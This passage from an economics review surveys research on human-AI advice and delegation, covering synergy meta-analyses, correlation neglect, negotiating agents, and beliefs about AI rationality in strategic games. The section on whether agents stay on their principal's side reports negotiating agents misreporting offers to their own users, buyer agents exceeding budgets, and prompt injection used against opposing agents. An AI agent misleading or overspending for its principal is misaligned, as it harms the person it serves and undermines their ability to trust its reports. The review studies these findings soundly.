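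All of these experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they predate current models, and most did not involve generative AI. The same researchers have since built an automated meta-analysis in which AI agents find and read new papers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports results for generative AI from 420 papers. The pattern is much the same, with combinations beating people alone by 0.53 and falling 0.35 short of the better of the person or the AI alone.

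The evidence for that shortfall comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experimenters tested the AI by itself. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to test older models. But a better model would not necessarily remove the shortfall. As AI systems overtake people at more tasks, more people will resemble the hotel reviewers, who did better with advice than without it but worse than the AI alone.

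People might do better if they could learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first posted in December 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. In a typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session and never found out whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

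The human-AI combination beat its better member by 0.30 when people received both feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, but fell short by 0.31 when they received explanations without feedback. The 0.30 figure comes from only 24 results and is compatible with no synergy. None of the experiments varied feedback while holding everything else fixed, so the studies with feedback may also have differed in other ways. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to apply the average shortfall to professionals who quickly learn the outcomes of their decisions.

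Conversation may also work better than one-way advice. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data on 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while talking to a model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time. Talking to GPT-4o, which scored 71% by itself, raised their accuracy by 24 percentage points, and talking to Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 39%, raised it by 16. The paper calls these increases synergy, although a gain over the person alone is usually called augmentation. But people working with GPT-4o were also more accurate than GPT-4o alone, and they improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself.

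They then applied the same method to 1,621 people who had received fixed advice with explanations. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. The two datasets differ in their tasks and AI systems as well as in whether people could reply, so conversation may not explain all of the difference in results. Both models in the conversations are also old, and people have fewer chances to improve on the answers of a model that seldom errs.

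*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports another exception. An optimisation algorithm recommended a stock order, a language model revised it, and a person made the final decision. The three together scored about 10% higher than the better of two pairs, the person with the algorithm and the language model with the algorithm.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Advice can mislead people who don't realise how much of it they already know. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of a disease, which is odds of 1 to 4. An X-ray multiplies the odds by 4 and raises the probability to 50%. An AI then examines the same X-ray and reports the same evidence. A doctor who treats this report as independent will multiply the odds by 4 again and reach 80%, although the report contains no new evidence. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

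Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when the mistake outweighs the value of the advice. A person and an AI each have a noisy estimate of an unknown quantity. Let $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ be the precision of their information, $\tau_0$ the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, and $\lambda$ the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. A person who treats the advice as independent has an expected squared error of

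$$\frac{T + 2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2}$$

where $T$ is the sum of the three precisions. Without advice, the person's error is $1/(\tau_0+\tau_H)$, and the AI's is $1/(\tau_0+\tau_A)$. The table shows the errors when $\tau_0 = \tau_H = 1$ and the person already has 60% of the AI's evidence.

| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Advised, double-counting | Advised, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
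| 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.504 | 0.489 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.50 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

Advice from the weak AI slightly worsens the estimates of a person who double-counts the overlap. If the AI is as good as the person, the pair does better than either would alone, but a stronger AI would do better without the person. Even weak advice helps if the overlap is below one half. If the overlap is above 75% in this example, the pair never beats both members, however good the AI is. A person who allows for the overlap never does worse after hearing advice and always improves on the AI's estimate, so in this model double-counting is the only reason to leave the person out.

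Correlation neglect is hard to detect in most of the experiments described above. It makes people too confident when an AI agrees with them, but a yes-or-no answer stays the same however confident they become. The mistake matters more when people choose an amount, such as how much to invest. Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in real tasks to future research, so economists can't yet tell which of these cases is most common.

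### Advice that replaces a person's own investigation

Even a perfectly rational person can make worse decisions after receiving accurate advice. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) explain this in *Does AI Help or Harm?* by assuming that people can investigate further after hearing an AI's advice, at a cost that rises with how much uncertainty they remove.

In their example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 3 if the illness is severe (10% of patients), 1 if it is mild (30%) and −3 if the patient has a condition that makes treatment harmful (60%). Not treating is worth 0. Without AI, the doctor runs tests that cost 0.244 on average and makes decisions worth 0.364, leaving a net benefit of 0.120.

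Now an AI tells the doctor whether the illness is severe, and is always right. The doctor treats the severe cases. Among the remaining patients, the harmful condition is twice as likely as the mild one, and further tests are no longer worth their cost, so the doctor treats none of them. The decisions are now worth 0.300, about 18% less than before, because patients with the mild illness go untreated. But the doctor spends nothing on tests, so the net benefit rises from 0.120 to 0.300.

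Whether the advice helped therefore depends on whose utility one measures. Ignoring the mild cases is optimal for a doctor who bears the cost of testing, but the decisions have become worse for a patient or insurer who cares only about treatment. An economist who left the cost of effort out of the doctor's utility function would mistake this rational response for an error.

Chen, Lin and Huang prove that advice can't lower the quality of a rational person's decisions in this way when there are two possible states of the world, though it can when there are three or more. Where such harm is possible, making advice gradually more informative can first lower the quality of decisions and then raise it, because the advice may discourage people from investigating even when it isn't yet good enough to replace what they would have found.

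### Advice that people follow only partway

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 American adults to write requests for financial advice and sent these to GPT-5.2. They then simulated the lives of people who followed its answers every year. Following the advice would bring most people closer than they are now to life-cycle theory, the standard account of how a rational person spreads spending over a lifetime. They would build up larger savings and hold diversified funds instead of individual shares or cryptocurrency. But GPT-5.2 relied on round numbers and told people who had lost their jobs to cut spending sharply, even when they had enough savings to avoid it.

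Real people follow such advice only in part. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each employee then saw either a cautious or an aggressive portfolio from a GPT-4 model and could revise their choice. The difference between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations. Most people moved towards the advice, but those who revised moved only about halfway. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference. The recommendation changed how much risk people took, but had no detectable effect on how much return they could expect for that risk.

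Suppose that an AI's advice is exactly right and that a person's loss is proportional to the square of their distance from it. Someone who moves 37% of the way to the advice removes about 60% of the loss, because $1 - 0.63^2 \approx 0.60$, but 63% of their original error remains.

People's opinion of an adviser poorly predicts how closely they will follow its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot, discussed it with another person, or had no discussion. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but their donations did not differ between the three groups.

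### One decision-maker, or a person with an extra signal?

An economist can't treat a human-AI pair as near-optimal just because the AI is. Suppose an AI is right 98% of the time and advises a person who is right 70% of the time. If the person takes 34% of right advice and rejects 80% of wrong advice, as people did in the ten datasets, the pair is right only 80% of the time. To reach 95%, the person would have to take about 86% of right advice.

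It is reasonable to treat a person and an AI adviser as one near-optimal decision-maker if tests of the two together show small losses. The evidence suggests looking for such pairs where the AI is close to optimal and the person almost always follows its advice, as might happen when a manager approves routine orders. It also suggests looking where an expert is already close to optimal, has information the AI lacks, and quickly learns whether each decision was right. If the person pays for their own investigations, the utility function should include that cost.

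In other cases it is safer to model a person who makes mistakes and receives an additional signal. For a choice of degree, the simplest version is

$$x = (1-w)\,x_H + w\,x_{AI}$$

where $x_H$ is what the person would have chosen alone, $x_{AI}$ is the advice, and $w$ is the weight the person gives it. The pension experiment suggests a $w$ of about 0.37, but other tasks will need their own estimates.

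This model gives a different forecast for a market in which many people consult the same AI. Suppose 10,000 people make independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the AI's advice contains a single error, shared by everyone, that is typically as large. With $w = 0.37$, each person's expected squared error falls by 47%, because their own error and the AI's partly cancel. But the standard deviation of the average error across the market rises from $0.01\sigma$ to $0.37\sigma$. A forecast that assumes everyone chooses optimally therefore becomes much less accurate, even though each person's choice is closer to the best one on average.

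## Can a person and the AI agent acting for them be treated as one rational player?

People who take advice from an AI still make the final decision. When people delegate instead, an AI agent negotiates, buys or bids for them, and they may see only the result. The simplest model of delegation treats the agent and the person it acts for (the principal) as a single player with the principal's goals and the agent's skills.

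This shortcut works if the principal conveys the goal, the agent pursues it, and the agent is good at doing so. Let $u$ be the principal's utility function and $a^*$ the best action for the principal. Let $a_I$ be the best action according to the instructions, $a_G$ the best action for the goal the agent really pursues, and $a$ the action it takes. The principal's loss is then

$$u(a^*)-u(a) = \underbrace{[u(a^*)-u(a_I)]}_{\text{instructions}} + \underbrace{[u(a_I)-u(a_G)]}_{\text{pursuit}} + \underbrace{[u(a_G)-u(a)]}_{\text{competence}}$$

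A person and their AI agent are approximately rational as a pair if the person's errors in writing instructions and the agent's errors in carrying them out add up to a small loss for the person. Experiments in which researchers write the instructions leave out the person's errors, so an agent can perform almost perfectly in them and still serve the person badly. The two kinds of error can also cancel, as when an agent acts too cautiously on instructions that were too aggressive.

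### Why instructions are incomplete

Prompts, like employment contracts, are incomplete. Suppose a flat may or may not have each of ten features, such as a balcony or a lift. A principal who insists on three of them leaves 128 acceptable combinations of the other seven, and the agent has to guess how the principal would rank them.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides an example of such guesses. The company gave 69 employees \$100 each and had its Claude models interview them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then traded the employees' belongings without consulting them again, and made 186 deals worth just over \$4,000. One agent judged its owner's taste well but bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had, which nobody had told it about.

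An agent can fill some gaps in what it knows by asking the person it acts for. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of negotiating agent across seven games, eight models and 11,200 runs. One kind received a full description of the principal's preferences and negotiated alone. The other had to ask a user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, about those preferences and get the user's approval for the final deal. The agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average. Consulting the user at the start produced about half of this gain, and there was no gain when the user only sent messages such as "I'll leave it to you".

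The agents that negotiated alone already knew the preferences, so missing information can't explain the difference. The gains were largest in haggling over a price (36%) and in splitting \$100 (26%). There were no gains in two games where both sides could benefit by trading items they valued differently. The users therefore seem to have made their agents bargain harder, which mostly takes money from the other side. Only one side had a user in these tests, so much of the advantage might disappear if both did.

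### The same goal in different hands

Principals may get different results just because they want different things. Imas, Lee and Misra ruled this out in *Agentic Interactions* (2026) by giving everyone the same goal. Participants wrote instructions for one AI agent that would buy a used Toyota Camry and another that would sell one. The seller could trade the car in for \$18,000 and the buyer could go to a dealer and pay \$22,000, so a deal created a surplus of \$4,000 for them to split, and neither gained anything without one. Participants saw examples of good and bad prompts and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked. Each participant's bonus was their average share of the surplus across the two roles, divided by 1,000, so an even split in both paid \$2. For comparison, other participants negotiated directly with one another over the same car.

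Results varied at least as much when AI agents negotiated as when people did. Random variation in the language model's output could have caused this, so Imas and colleagues matched each agent with different counterparties, and found that results depended systematically on who had written the instructions. The writers' individual characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no access to this information. Numerical summaries of the instructions' text explained 63%. Some traits, such as gender and personality, had the opposite effect when people negotiated directly. The researchers also report that better models made little difference. They call the ability to get an agent to act on one's goal "machine fluency", and found that it varied significantly from person to person.

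Two rational sides could settle anywhere between \$18,000 and \$22,000, so varied prices alone don't show irrationality. But the experiment is strong evidence against modelling everyone who uses the same AI as the same player. An economist who can read the prompts should also predict outcomes much better than one who knows only who wrote them.

Anthropic found almost the reverse in a market where AI agents traded for its employees. It ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 as an agent instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got \$2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid \$2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was \$12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect after adjusting for the higher asking prices of sellers who gave that instruction.

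The contrast may be due to how people gave their instructions. The car traders wrote and tested a whole strategy, whereas the employees answered an interviewer's questions and Anthropic turned their answers into prompts. Differences in skill probably matter less when people answer a good interviewer's questions than when they write a strategy from scratch. Anthropic's test was also small and compared only broad styles of bargaining.

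People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce.

A principal who writes well still has to decide what kind of negotiator to ask for. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which 278 people from over 40 countries wrote prompts for AI negotiators. The 451 resulting agents conducted 180,098 negotiations over furniture prices, a rental contract and a job offer. GPT-4.5 rated how much each prompt emphasised warmth and dominance, and the researchers estimated how these ratings related to the negotiation results.

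Warm agents earned less per deal than colder agents but more overall, because they reached more deals. Dominant agents got better terms, but their conversations were longer, and longer conversations were associated with failure to agree. Suppose a warm agent closes 90% of its negotiations and gets 45% of the surplus in each deal, while a dominant one closes 70% and gets 55%. The warm agent averages 40.5% of the surplus per negotiation and the dominant one 38.5%. An owner who judged agents only by their completed deals would choose the dominant one, even though it earns less overall. The competition didn't assign prompts at random, so people who asked for warmth may also have written better prompts in other ways.

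### Does the agent stay on its principal's side?

Most AI agents learned to help whoever they are talking to. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) points out that this habit is "precisely wrong" in a negotiation, where that is the other side. Some prompts in the 2025 competition used prompt injection, sending the other agent text designed to make it follow new instructions. A player whose goals can change because of what an opponent writes does not fit the standard definition of a game.

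Agents can also mislead their own principals. In Pan and colleagues' tests, agents acting for a user misled that user in 14.3% of games, for example by reporting an offer of \$52 when it was \$48. How often agents did this was unrelated to how much they earned, so an economist could not detect it from payoffs alone.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyer agents sometimes exceeded their budgets or offered more than the retail price. They also tended to settle early when the budget was high, despite instructions to get the lowest price possible. An enforced spending limit would not stop them from settling early.

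### Delegates, advisers and coaches

Delegating to an AI can still work better than taking its advice. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people bargained in groups of three, exchanging coloured chips that each player valued differently. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. An adviser recommended moves, a coach commented on the player's planned moves, and a delegate moved for the player. Players decided each turn whether to use the help. The table shows the share of the possible gains that groups achieved with each kind of help, alongside a baseline from an earlier experiment without AI.

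| Help available | Share of possible gains | Offers made with AI | Players who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | – | 21.4% |
| Adviser | 54.3% | 54.9% | 44.0% |
| Coach | 56.3% | 43.4% | 15.2% |
| Delegate | 62.1% | 48.5% | 19.3% |

The delegate's advantage over the baseline was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.03) but not after correcting for tests of three kinds of help (p = 0.10). The advantage still has a plausible explanation. People tend to offer even swaps, such as one chip for one chip, while the delegate proposed larger, uneven trades that left both sides better off. Players with an adviser received similar suggestions but sent them unchanged only 71% of the time.

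Delegation may also benefit people who don't delegate. In the delegate games, players who made all their own offers still gained about 22% more than the baseline, apparently because they received better offers, but this result was not significant after correction either. A model that counts only the benefits to those who delegate could therefore underestimate the total benefit.

The experiment also raises a problem for treating the person and the AI as one player. Players in the delegate games used the AI for 49% of offers but only 26% of replies, so control passed back and forth within a game. One utility function may not describe both the person's choices and the AI's. Their choices can differ even when their earnings are similar. In an experiment on similar bargaining games, Qian and Zhu (2026) found that people and language models earned comparable amounts, but that the models made more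 concessions and people made fair-looking offers that others rejected more often.

### Treating the AI as a player

An economist can instead give the AI agent its own information, beliefs and utility function, and let the principal decide whether to use it. Suppose a shop's best stock order varies from month to month with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 100$ units, and the owner knows only the average. A wholesaler offers an agent that knows the best order exactly but always buys $b = 30$ units too many. If the owner's loss is the square of the error, the expected monthly loss is $\sigma^2 = 10{,}000$ from ordering the average amount and $b^2 = 900$ from delegating. The owner should delegate whenever the bias $b$ is smaller than $\sigma$.

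A fully rational owner may therefore knowingly use an agent that works partly for someone else. The single-player model would leave out the 30 extra units. They matter in a market forecast because every shop with the same agent over-orders by the same amount. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose objectives an agent may also reflect.

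Several biased AIs can be less harmful than one. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, consider a user who consults $k$ AIs before acting. The user's utility from action $a$ in state of the world $y$ is $u(a,y)$, and AI $i$ has its own utility function $U_i(a,y)$. The main assumption is that some weighted average of the AIs' utilities, shifted by a constant $c$, is always close to the user's:

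$$\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\Big| \le \varepsilon$$

The weights $w_i$ are not negative and add up to 1. The basic theorem states that in any Nash equilibrium among the AIs' providers, the user does at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than with an AI that fully shared the user's goals. It has three further conditions:

- Each provider commits in advance to how its AI will converse.
- The user knows these rules and makes the best possible use of the AIs.
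- An AI that shared the user's goals could enable the user to find the best action.

The proof starts from the fact that, in equilibrium, no provider would gain by switching to the conversation rule that is best for the user. After such a switch, the user would take the best action whichever provider had switched. Every switch therefore has the same outcome, so we can average the providers' utilities using the weights $w_i$. This average is no higher after a switch than in equilibrium. It also tracks the user's utility to within $\varepsilon$ in both situations, so the user is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse off in equilibrium than after a switch.

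Suppose a doctor chooses between drugs A and B. One AI shares the doctor's goals but gets an extra 0.2 when the doctor prescribes A, and another gets the same bonus for B. The average of their utilities is the doctor's utility plus 0.1 whichever drug the doctor picks, so the biases cancel and $\varepsilon$ is zero. With only the first AI, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the doctor could lose up to 0.2. If both AIs are present but the doctor can also prescribe nothing, their average adds 0.1 to the doctor's utility for either drug and nothing for no treatment. Competition doesn't cancel this bias because both AIs share it, and the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.1.

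To test the main assumption, Collina and colleagues had language models judge 1,000 ethical scenarios using up to 100 rewordings of one prompt. They also compared models' answers to opinion poll questions with people's answers. In both tests, some mixture of the models matched the target much better than any single model. The rewordings were a fairly easy test, because their errors are likely to be close to random. The poll data are more convincing, but a good mixture can exist even if real companies don't compete in the way the theorem requires.

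The theorem replaces an assumption about the AIs' goals with one about their providers' rationality. Collina and colleagues prove a similar result for a less rational user, who sometimes makes mistakes but makes worse ones less often. In a third version, the user tests all the AIs and works only with the best, which resembles hiring an agent, although the user still takes the final action. That version needs no assumption about how much an aligned AI could teach the user.

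### Choosing an agent's goals as a strategic move

Treating a person and their AI agent as one player can fail even if the agent is flawless and obedient, because a rational person may want an agent with goals that differ from their own. Hadfield and Koh trace this idea to Thomas Schelling's work in 1960 and describe a two-stage game in which people choose their AI agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. Developers can in theory give an AI agent almost any preferences, whereas employers have only limited influence over a human representative's preferences.

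Take the two-firm output market again, where the price is 12 minus total output. Firm 1 tells its agent to maximise profit plus a bonus of $v$ for each unit sold, and firm 2's agent maximises profit alone. Firm 1's agent responds to the rival's output $q_2$ by producing

$$q_1 = \frac{12 + v - q_2}{2}$$

The best bonus for firm 1 is $v = 3$. Its agent then produces 6, firm 2's agent cuts back from 4 to 3, and the price falls from 4 to 3. Firm 1's profit rises from 16 to 18, while firm 2's falls to 9. Judged by profit alone, firm 1's agent looks irrational, because it could earn 20.25 by producing 4.5 while firm 2's agent produces 3. But firm 2's agent would not have cut back to 3 if it had faced an agent that behaved that way.

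If both owners choose bonuses, each sets $v = 2.4$ in equilibrium. Each agent produces 4.8, the price is 2.4, and each firm earns 11.52, or 28% less than if neither owner had used a bonus. Buyers gain from the lower price. An economist who assumed that the agents maximised profit would predict a price of 4, which is two-thirds too high.

The tactic works only if the rival can see the agent's goal and believes the owner won't change it. If firm 2 expects an ordinary profit-maximiser and keeps producing 4, an agent with a bonus of 3 produces 5.5 and earns only 13.75. A private prompt is therefore a poor commitment, and published code is a better one. Hadfield and Koh note that agents able to read each other's code can both cooperate in equilibrium, even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

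In bargaining, principals often prefer an agent that is less eager to agree than they are. Suppose the two car agents split the difference between the highest price the buyer's agent will accept and the lowest price the seller's agent will accept. If both agents use their principals' true limits of \$22,000 and \$18,000, the price is \$20,000. If the buyer's agent instead refuses to pay more than \$20,000, the price falls to \$19,000. But if the seller's agent also refuses to go below \$21,000, there is no deal, and the two sides lose the \$4,000 gain they could have shared. Hadfield and Koh worry about this kind of "race to the bottom". *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) likewise models the design of agents as a game with collectively harmful equilibria, and proposes mediators to change the designers' incentives.

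Principals may also lie to an agent that they trust completely. Suppose two people bid for a painting, each person's value for it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and each person's agent bids whatever value that person reports. Honesty is best if the winner pays the second-highest bid, but if the winner pays their own bid, each person should report half their true value in equilibrium. Each person and their agent together then bid as one rational bidder would, but an economist who took the reported values as true would estimate each person's value at half of what it is.

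*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) proves a general version of this equivalence. When principals choose what to report to their agents, the equilibria are the same as in the original game with each player limited to the strategies their agent can carry out. Whether principals report honestly also depends on how their agents work. For agents that learn by minimising regret, the auction that rewards honest reporting is the one in which winners pay their own bids.

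### Which model suits which case

The single-player model suits narrow tasks where the principal can state the goal in full and check afterwards whether the agent met it, such as bidding for an item of known value. For the model to fit, the agent should also have few ways to serve anyone else, and rivals should not be able to observe its instructions. If the agent can carry out only some strategies, the modeller should limit the combined player to those.

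When principals write open-ended instructions, it is better to model many different players, even if they all use the same AI. An economist would need to test agents with prompts from real users and estimate how the results vary. A test with one expert's prompt would measure the AI's competence but miss how users differ in machine fluency.

A model should give an AI agent its own utility function when there is independent evidence that the agent has a stable goal different from the principal's, such as a wholesaler's commission or a measured tendency to favour one marketplace. If rivals can observe an agent's goal, the model should also include an earlier stage in which the principals choose their agents' goals.

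Competing principals may also hand their decisions to the same AI service. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) models such an intermediary as choosing everyone's actions jointly, limited by the need to keep its clients delegating. If two sellers use one pricing service, treating each seller and its agent as an independent player could miss the coordination a regulator is looking for.

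## Do people and AI agents judge each other's rationality correctly?

Economists can count on rational players to reach an equilibrium only if the players also judge one another correctly. Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions for two players include each knowing that the other is rational and what the other expects. In their example, a car buyer could know what a salesman expects by knowing the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain. People have few such statistics about AI agents, and each new model makes the old statistics less useful.

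In the guessing game, the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A perfect reasoner can lose this game just by overrating the other players. If it believes that they are perfect reasoners too, it guesses 0. But if a large group averages 36, the target is 24, and 0 loses to any guess from 1 to 47.

### Do language models overrate people?

*AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, a news article from HSE University, reports that models such as ChatGPT and Claude often lose this kind of game by playing "too smart". In the underlying study, *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) collected 50 guesses from each of five models in 16 versions of the game. The prompts described the opponents as the participants in earlier experiments, so the researchers could compare the models' guesses with people's. The models nearly always guessed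 lower than people had.

But even a player with correct beliefs about the others guesses below the human average, because the target is only a fraction of the average. A guess below the human average therefore doesn't show that a model overrates people's rationality. For comparison, the table also gives the best guess, the number that would have hit the target exactly if the model had joined 17 people with the average shown.

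| Opponents and target | People's average | Best guess | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, half the average | 27.1 | 13.1 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Students, two-thirds | 36.7 | 24.0 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Economics students, two-thirds | 29.3 | 19.2 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
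| Academic conference audience, two-thirds | 19.0 | 12.4 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

Eleven of the models' 20 averages are below the best guess and nine are above it. Only Llama 4 Maverick guessed too low in all four versions, which is what a player who overrated people would do. The two GPT models guessed too high in three of the four. HSE's headline therefore fits Llama well but fits the GPT models badly.

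The guesses are also an imperfect measure of what the models expected of people. The prompt described each model as having the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents and mentioned no prize. Some guesses may reflect poor reasoning rather than wrong beliefs. With only two players, the lower guess always wins, so 0 is the best choice whatever the other player does. None of the models pointed this out in their explanations, and their average guesses against an economics student ranged from 19 to 26.

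The models adjusted their guesses to the opponents described in the prompt. In a guessing game with a target of two-thirds of the average guess, Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 0.4 on average against people with high scores on a test of cognitive reflection, and 24.9 against people with low scores. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) tested 28 models on the guessing game, and 21 of them guessed lower against other AI models than against people, and lowest against models "like you". These 21 models apparently treat people as less rational than AI, but they could still overestimate the rationality of both.

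### What people expect from AI

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played the guessing game in groups of three for a prize of £3, first against one another and later against ChatGPT and Claude. Their average guess was 29 against students and 23 against the chatbots, and the share who guessed 0 rose from 4% to 15%. Of the 11 students who guessed 0 against the chatbots, six expected the chatbots to reason their way to 0, and four expected them to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone would share the prize.

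Practice may explain part of the change, because every student played against people first. In the three sessions where students had already tried other versions of the game, the difference in average guesses was smaller and not statistically significant.

The students who guessed 0 were wrong about the chatbots. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, both now long outdated, each chose 50. The students still won, because with guesses of 0, 50 and 50, the target is 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Any guess below 50 would have won, so a student could badly misjudge the chatbots and still do well.

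People can play differently against the same opponent depending on what they are told about it. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, had 1,395 people in the UK bid against either another person or an AI for a prize of 100 points in each of 30 rounds. Both players paid their bids but only the higher bidder won the prize, so a player who fell behind had a reason to keep raising. The researchers told participants only true things about their opponents, but in varying detail.

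When the actual opponent was the same, telling participants that they faced or might face a person raised the median price by 6.7 points. Mentioning an AI "trained to play optimally" lowered it by 8.8 points, but saying only "an AI" had no detectable effect. Actually facing an AI instead of a person lowered the price by 9.3 points, so the wording mattered about as much as the opponent. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, but does not specify how to describe it.

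The description "trained to play optimally" was accurate but easy to misread. The training gave more weight to decisions that had worked well in 206 matches between people, and the AI it produced lost 85 points in its median match. The AI also never conceded when it was only one step behind, so participants could win a round only by raising their bid when they were already ahead. An exploratory analysis suggests that the description made participants raise less often in that position. It is unclear whether this cost them money, because many rounds were not worth winning.

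People can also earn less in bargaining when they are labelled as AI. In Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, 2,234 Americans bargained in groups of three over how to split 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing. All the players were human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI to the others. In groups with both labels, "AI" players earned about 18% less than "human" ones. When a "human" player faced one opponent of each kind, their first offer averaged 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Saying that the AI acted on behalf of a person made little difference.

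These players may have expected an AI to accept less or felt that it deserved less, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The effect also depends on the setting. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that when players saw only anonymous group results, the group's behaviour predicted cooperation and the AI label did not. Still, a person who delegates to an AI agent may get a worse deal even if the agent bargains exactly as they would have.

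### When the equilibrium bid loses money

Wrong beliefs can be costly in common-value auctions, where an item is worth the same to every bidder but nobody knows its exact value. Suppose two wallets each contain between \$0 and \$100, with every amount equally likely. Two bidders each look inside a different wallet, then bid for the pair. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid.

A bidder who sees \$40 might expect the other wallet to hold \$50, the average, and bid \$90. If the rival reasons the same way, this bid wins only when the other wallet holds less than \$40. The winner then pays \$50 plus the contents of the other wallet for a prize worth \$40 plus those contents, and loses \$10. Winning is evidence that the prize is worth less than the winner thought, a problem economists call the winner's curse.

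In equilibrium, each bidder allows for this by bidding twice what they see, or \$80 in this case. This bid works well only against a rival who is also rational. If both bid this way, the winner always makes a profit. But against the naive rival, an \$80 bid wins whenever the other wallet holds less than \$30, and each win loses \$10. Someone who sees \$40 and knows that the rival is naive should bid \$50 or less and never win.

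Language models also suffer from the winner's curse. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) simulated common-value auctions among GPT-4o bidders in which winners paid their own bids. The winners lost 2.54 on average with four bidders and 5.55 with seven. With more bidders, the highest estimate is likely to be further above the true value, so bidders need to bid further below their own estimates.

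*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested ChatGPT and DeepSeek in common-value auctions against programs that simulated human bidders and programs that made equilibrium bids. When their estimates of the value were high, both models bid somewhat below those estimates but still too much, and suffered from the winner's curse. Equilibrium bids were not always the best response to such aggressive opponents, especially in larger auctions and when the value was more uncertain. The experiment helps show how a person should bid against these models, but it can't show how people would bid because no real people took part.

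### Sensible choices that miss the equilibrium

Players who respond optimally to false beliefs can also miss the equilibrium in a mixed population. Suppose a person runs firm 1 in the two-firm output market and an AI agent runs firm 2. The person expects the agent to be ruthless and produce 6, so she produces 3. The agent expects a textbook rival that produces 4, so it produces 4.

The price is then 5, which is 25% above the equilibrium price of 4. The person earns 15 and could have earned 16, while the agent earns 20 and could have earned 20.25. Both players would pass a test of their ability to find a best response, so an economist would also need to know what each expects the other to do in order to predict the price.

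### Does experience correct wrong beliefs?

If the two firms meet again, the person can see that the agent produced 4, not 6. Such feedback often helps. When Nagel's players repeated the guessing game and saw earlier results, their guesses moved towards the equilibrium. In the workshop paper's auctions, information about past outcomes also reduced the winner's curse for the language models.

However, the gap between "human" and "AI" players in the bargaining experiment showed little sign of changing over ten rounds with the same partners. One possible reason is that a player who makes a low offer to an "AI" and sees it accepted has no reason to doubt that AI players settle for less. The theorems on learning have a similar limit, since players may learn to predict what happens in the game without learning what would have happened if they had acted differently.

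Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, provide the most detailed evidence on learning in mixed groups. In each round, players choose between two identical roads. If $n$ of $N$ players take a road, the trip takes

$$20 + 80\,\frac{n}{N}$$

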